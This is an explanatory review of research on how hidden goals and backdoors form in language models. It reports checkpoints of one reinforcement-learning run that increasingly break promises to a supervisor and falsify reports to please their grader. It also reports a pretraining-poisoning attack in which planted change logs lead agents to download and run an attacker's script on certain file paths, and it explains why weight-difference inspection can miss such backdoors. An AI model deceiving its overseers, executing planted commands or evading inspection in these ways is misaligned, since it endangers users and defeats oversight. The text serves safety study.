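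The best evidence of gradual growth comes from behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. It measured how much each checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) would reward.

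They could not simply observe whether the model did what the grader wanted, because the grader and the developer usually want the same thing. Instead, they set the two against each other:

1. Train one copy of the checkpoint on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
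3. Give both copies a coding task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish without it.
4. Compare how often they break the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. They also tested harmless coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints favored the grader's preference more strongly as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' preference between them changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others,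 and it was all measured in a single run.

Nobody set out to train this tendency, so it is closer to a naturally formed goal than any planted backdoor is. But it may not be deceptive alignment, since the test can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour and did not examine weights. An inspector could use their results to choose which checkpoints to subtract, but the early checkpoint already showed a 16-point difference, so it would not be a clean reference. The resulting update would also contain everything else the model learned between the two checkpoints, including better coding. Finding a dominant direction in that update would prove little, since ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics also produces one.

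Researchers can run grafting experiments when they have a clean counterpart. Nutter and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one on synthetic documents describing a model with a strong concern for animal welfare, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. For the control, they replaced the synthetic documents with ordinary text. They then subtracted the control's weights from the other version's and added the difference to a post-trained copy of the control.

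The resulting model scored 72 on a 100-point measure of how strongly a model expresses the concern, compared with 29 for the post-trained control. With a matched twin, subtraction therefore isolated a disposition learned before post-training well enough to transfer it to another model. This is good evidence that the lack of a twin is a real obstacle and that early learning can be at least partly separated from everything else a model learns.

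This case is favourable, however, because the researchers knew which documents to replace, and those documents made up half of the text in a short stage of training. They did not measure whether the difference was concentrated in a few directions.

The model that was trained on the synthetic documents and then itself post-trained scored only 46. Later training can evidently weaken a disposition learned earlier, and a model that develops a goal in the ordinary way also goes through that later training.

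Updates can also remain usable across many later checkpoints. Nutter and colleagues trained an animal-welfare adapter on OLMo-3-32B before post-training and added it to checkpoints from each later stage. On the final chat model, they measured how consistent the model's preferences were. The score was 61.3 without an adapter and 63.4 with the early one, but 32 to 44 with adapters trained at later stages. They suggest that what the early adapter learned is largely independent of what post-training changes. If so, a goal acquired early could persist in the final weights but leave little trace in the difference between later checkpoints.

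### Backdoors learned in pretraining

A backdoor planted through poisoned pretraining data is a test case between an ordinary backdoor and a gradually formed goal. It is deliberate and has a known trigger, but the model learns it while learning everything else. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer.

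In the most effective attack, ordinary-looking documents such as change logs stated that file paths containing "anthropic" should be handled with a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the command. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

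A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger, with a final success rate of 10.5%. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, it still worked on 1.4% of requests.

The attack rarely worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. It began to work during supervised fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data was clean. An inspector who compared the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that this stage had introduced the backdoor. If the inspector then subtracted the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones, the difference would contain only the update from clean data, because the link between trigger and command was already in the pretrained weights.

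The researchers also trained clean counterparts but compared the models' behaviour and abilities, not their weights. No published study appears to have directly compared the weight traces of backdoors learned in pretraining and in fine-tuning, so it is only a prediction that a behaviour learned over pretraining would leave no detectable trace.

Several researchers expect traces to be fainter in more realistic models. Szablewski and colleagues predict that the earlier in training a model learns a quirk, the harder it will be to detect, because the signal becomes more entangled with other learning. They varied only one late stage of training and used tools that read activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that realistic post-training on diverse data would leave much weaker and more widely distributed signals. No one has yet tested either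 prediction on weights.

Such a test would need at least three kinds of model with the same architecture: some that learned a backdoor in pretraining, some that learned the same backdoor in fine-tuning, and several clean ones. The backdoors would have to work equally well, since a weaker one might leave a fainter trace regardless of when it was learned. Comparing the clean models with each other would show how much training runs diverge without poisoning. If the fine-tuned backdoors stood out from this variation and the pretrained ones did not, that would be the first direct support for the prediction. The result would still concern a fixed rule linking a trigger to a command, which may be much easier to locate than a goal that affects behaviour in many situations.
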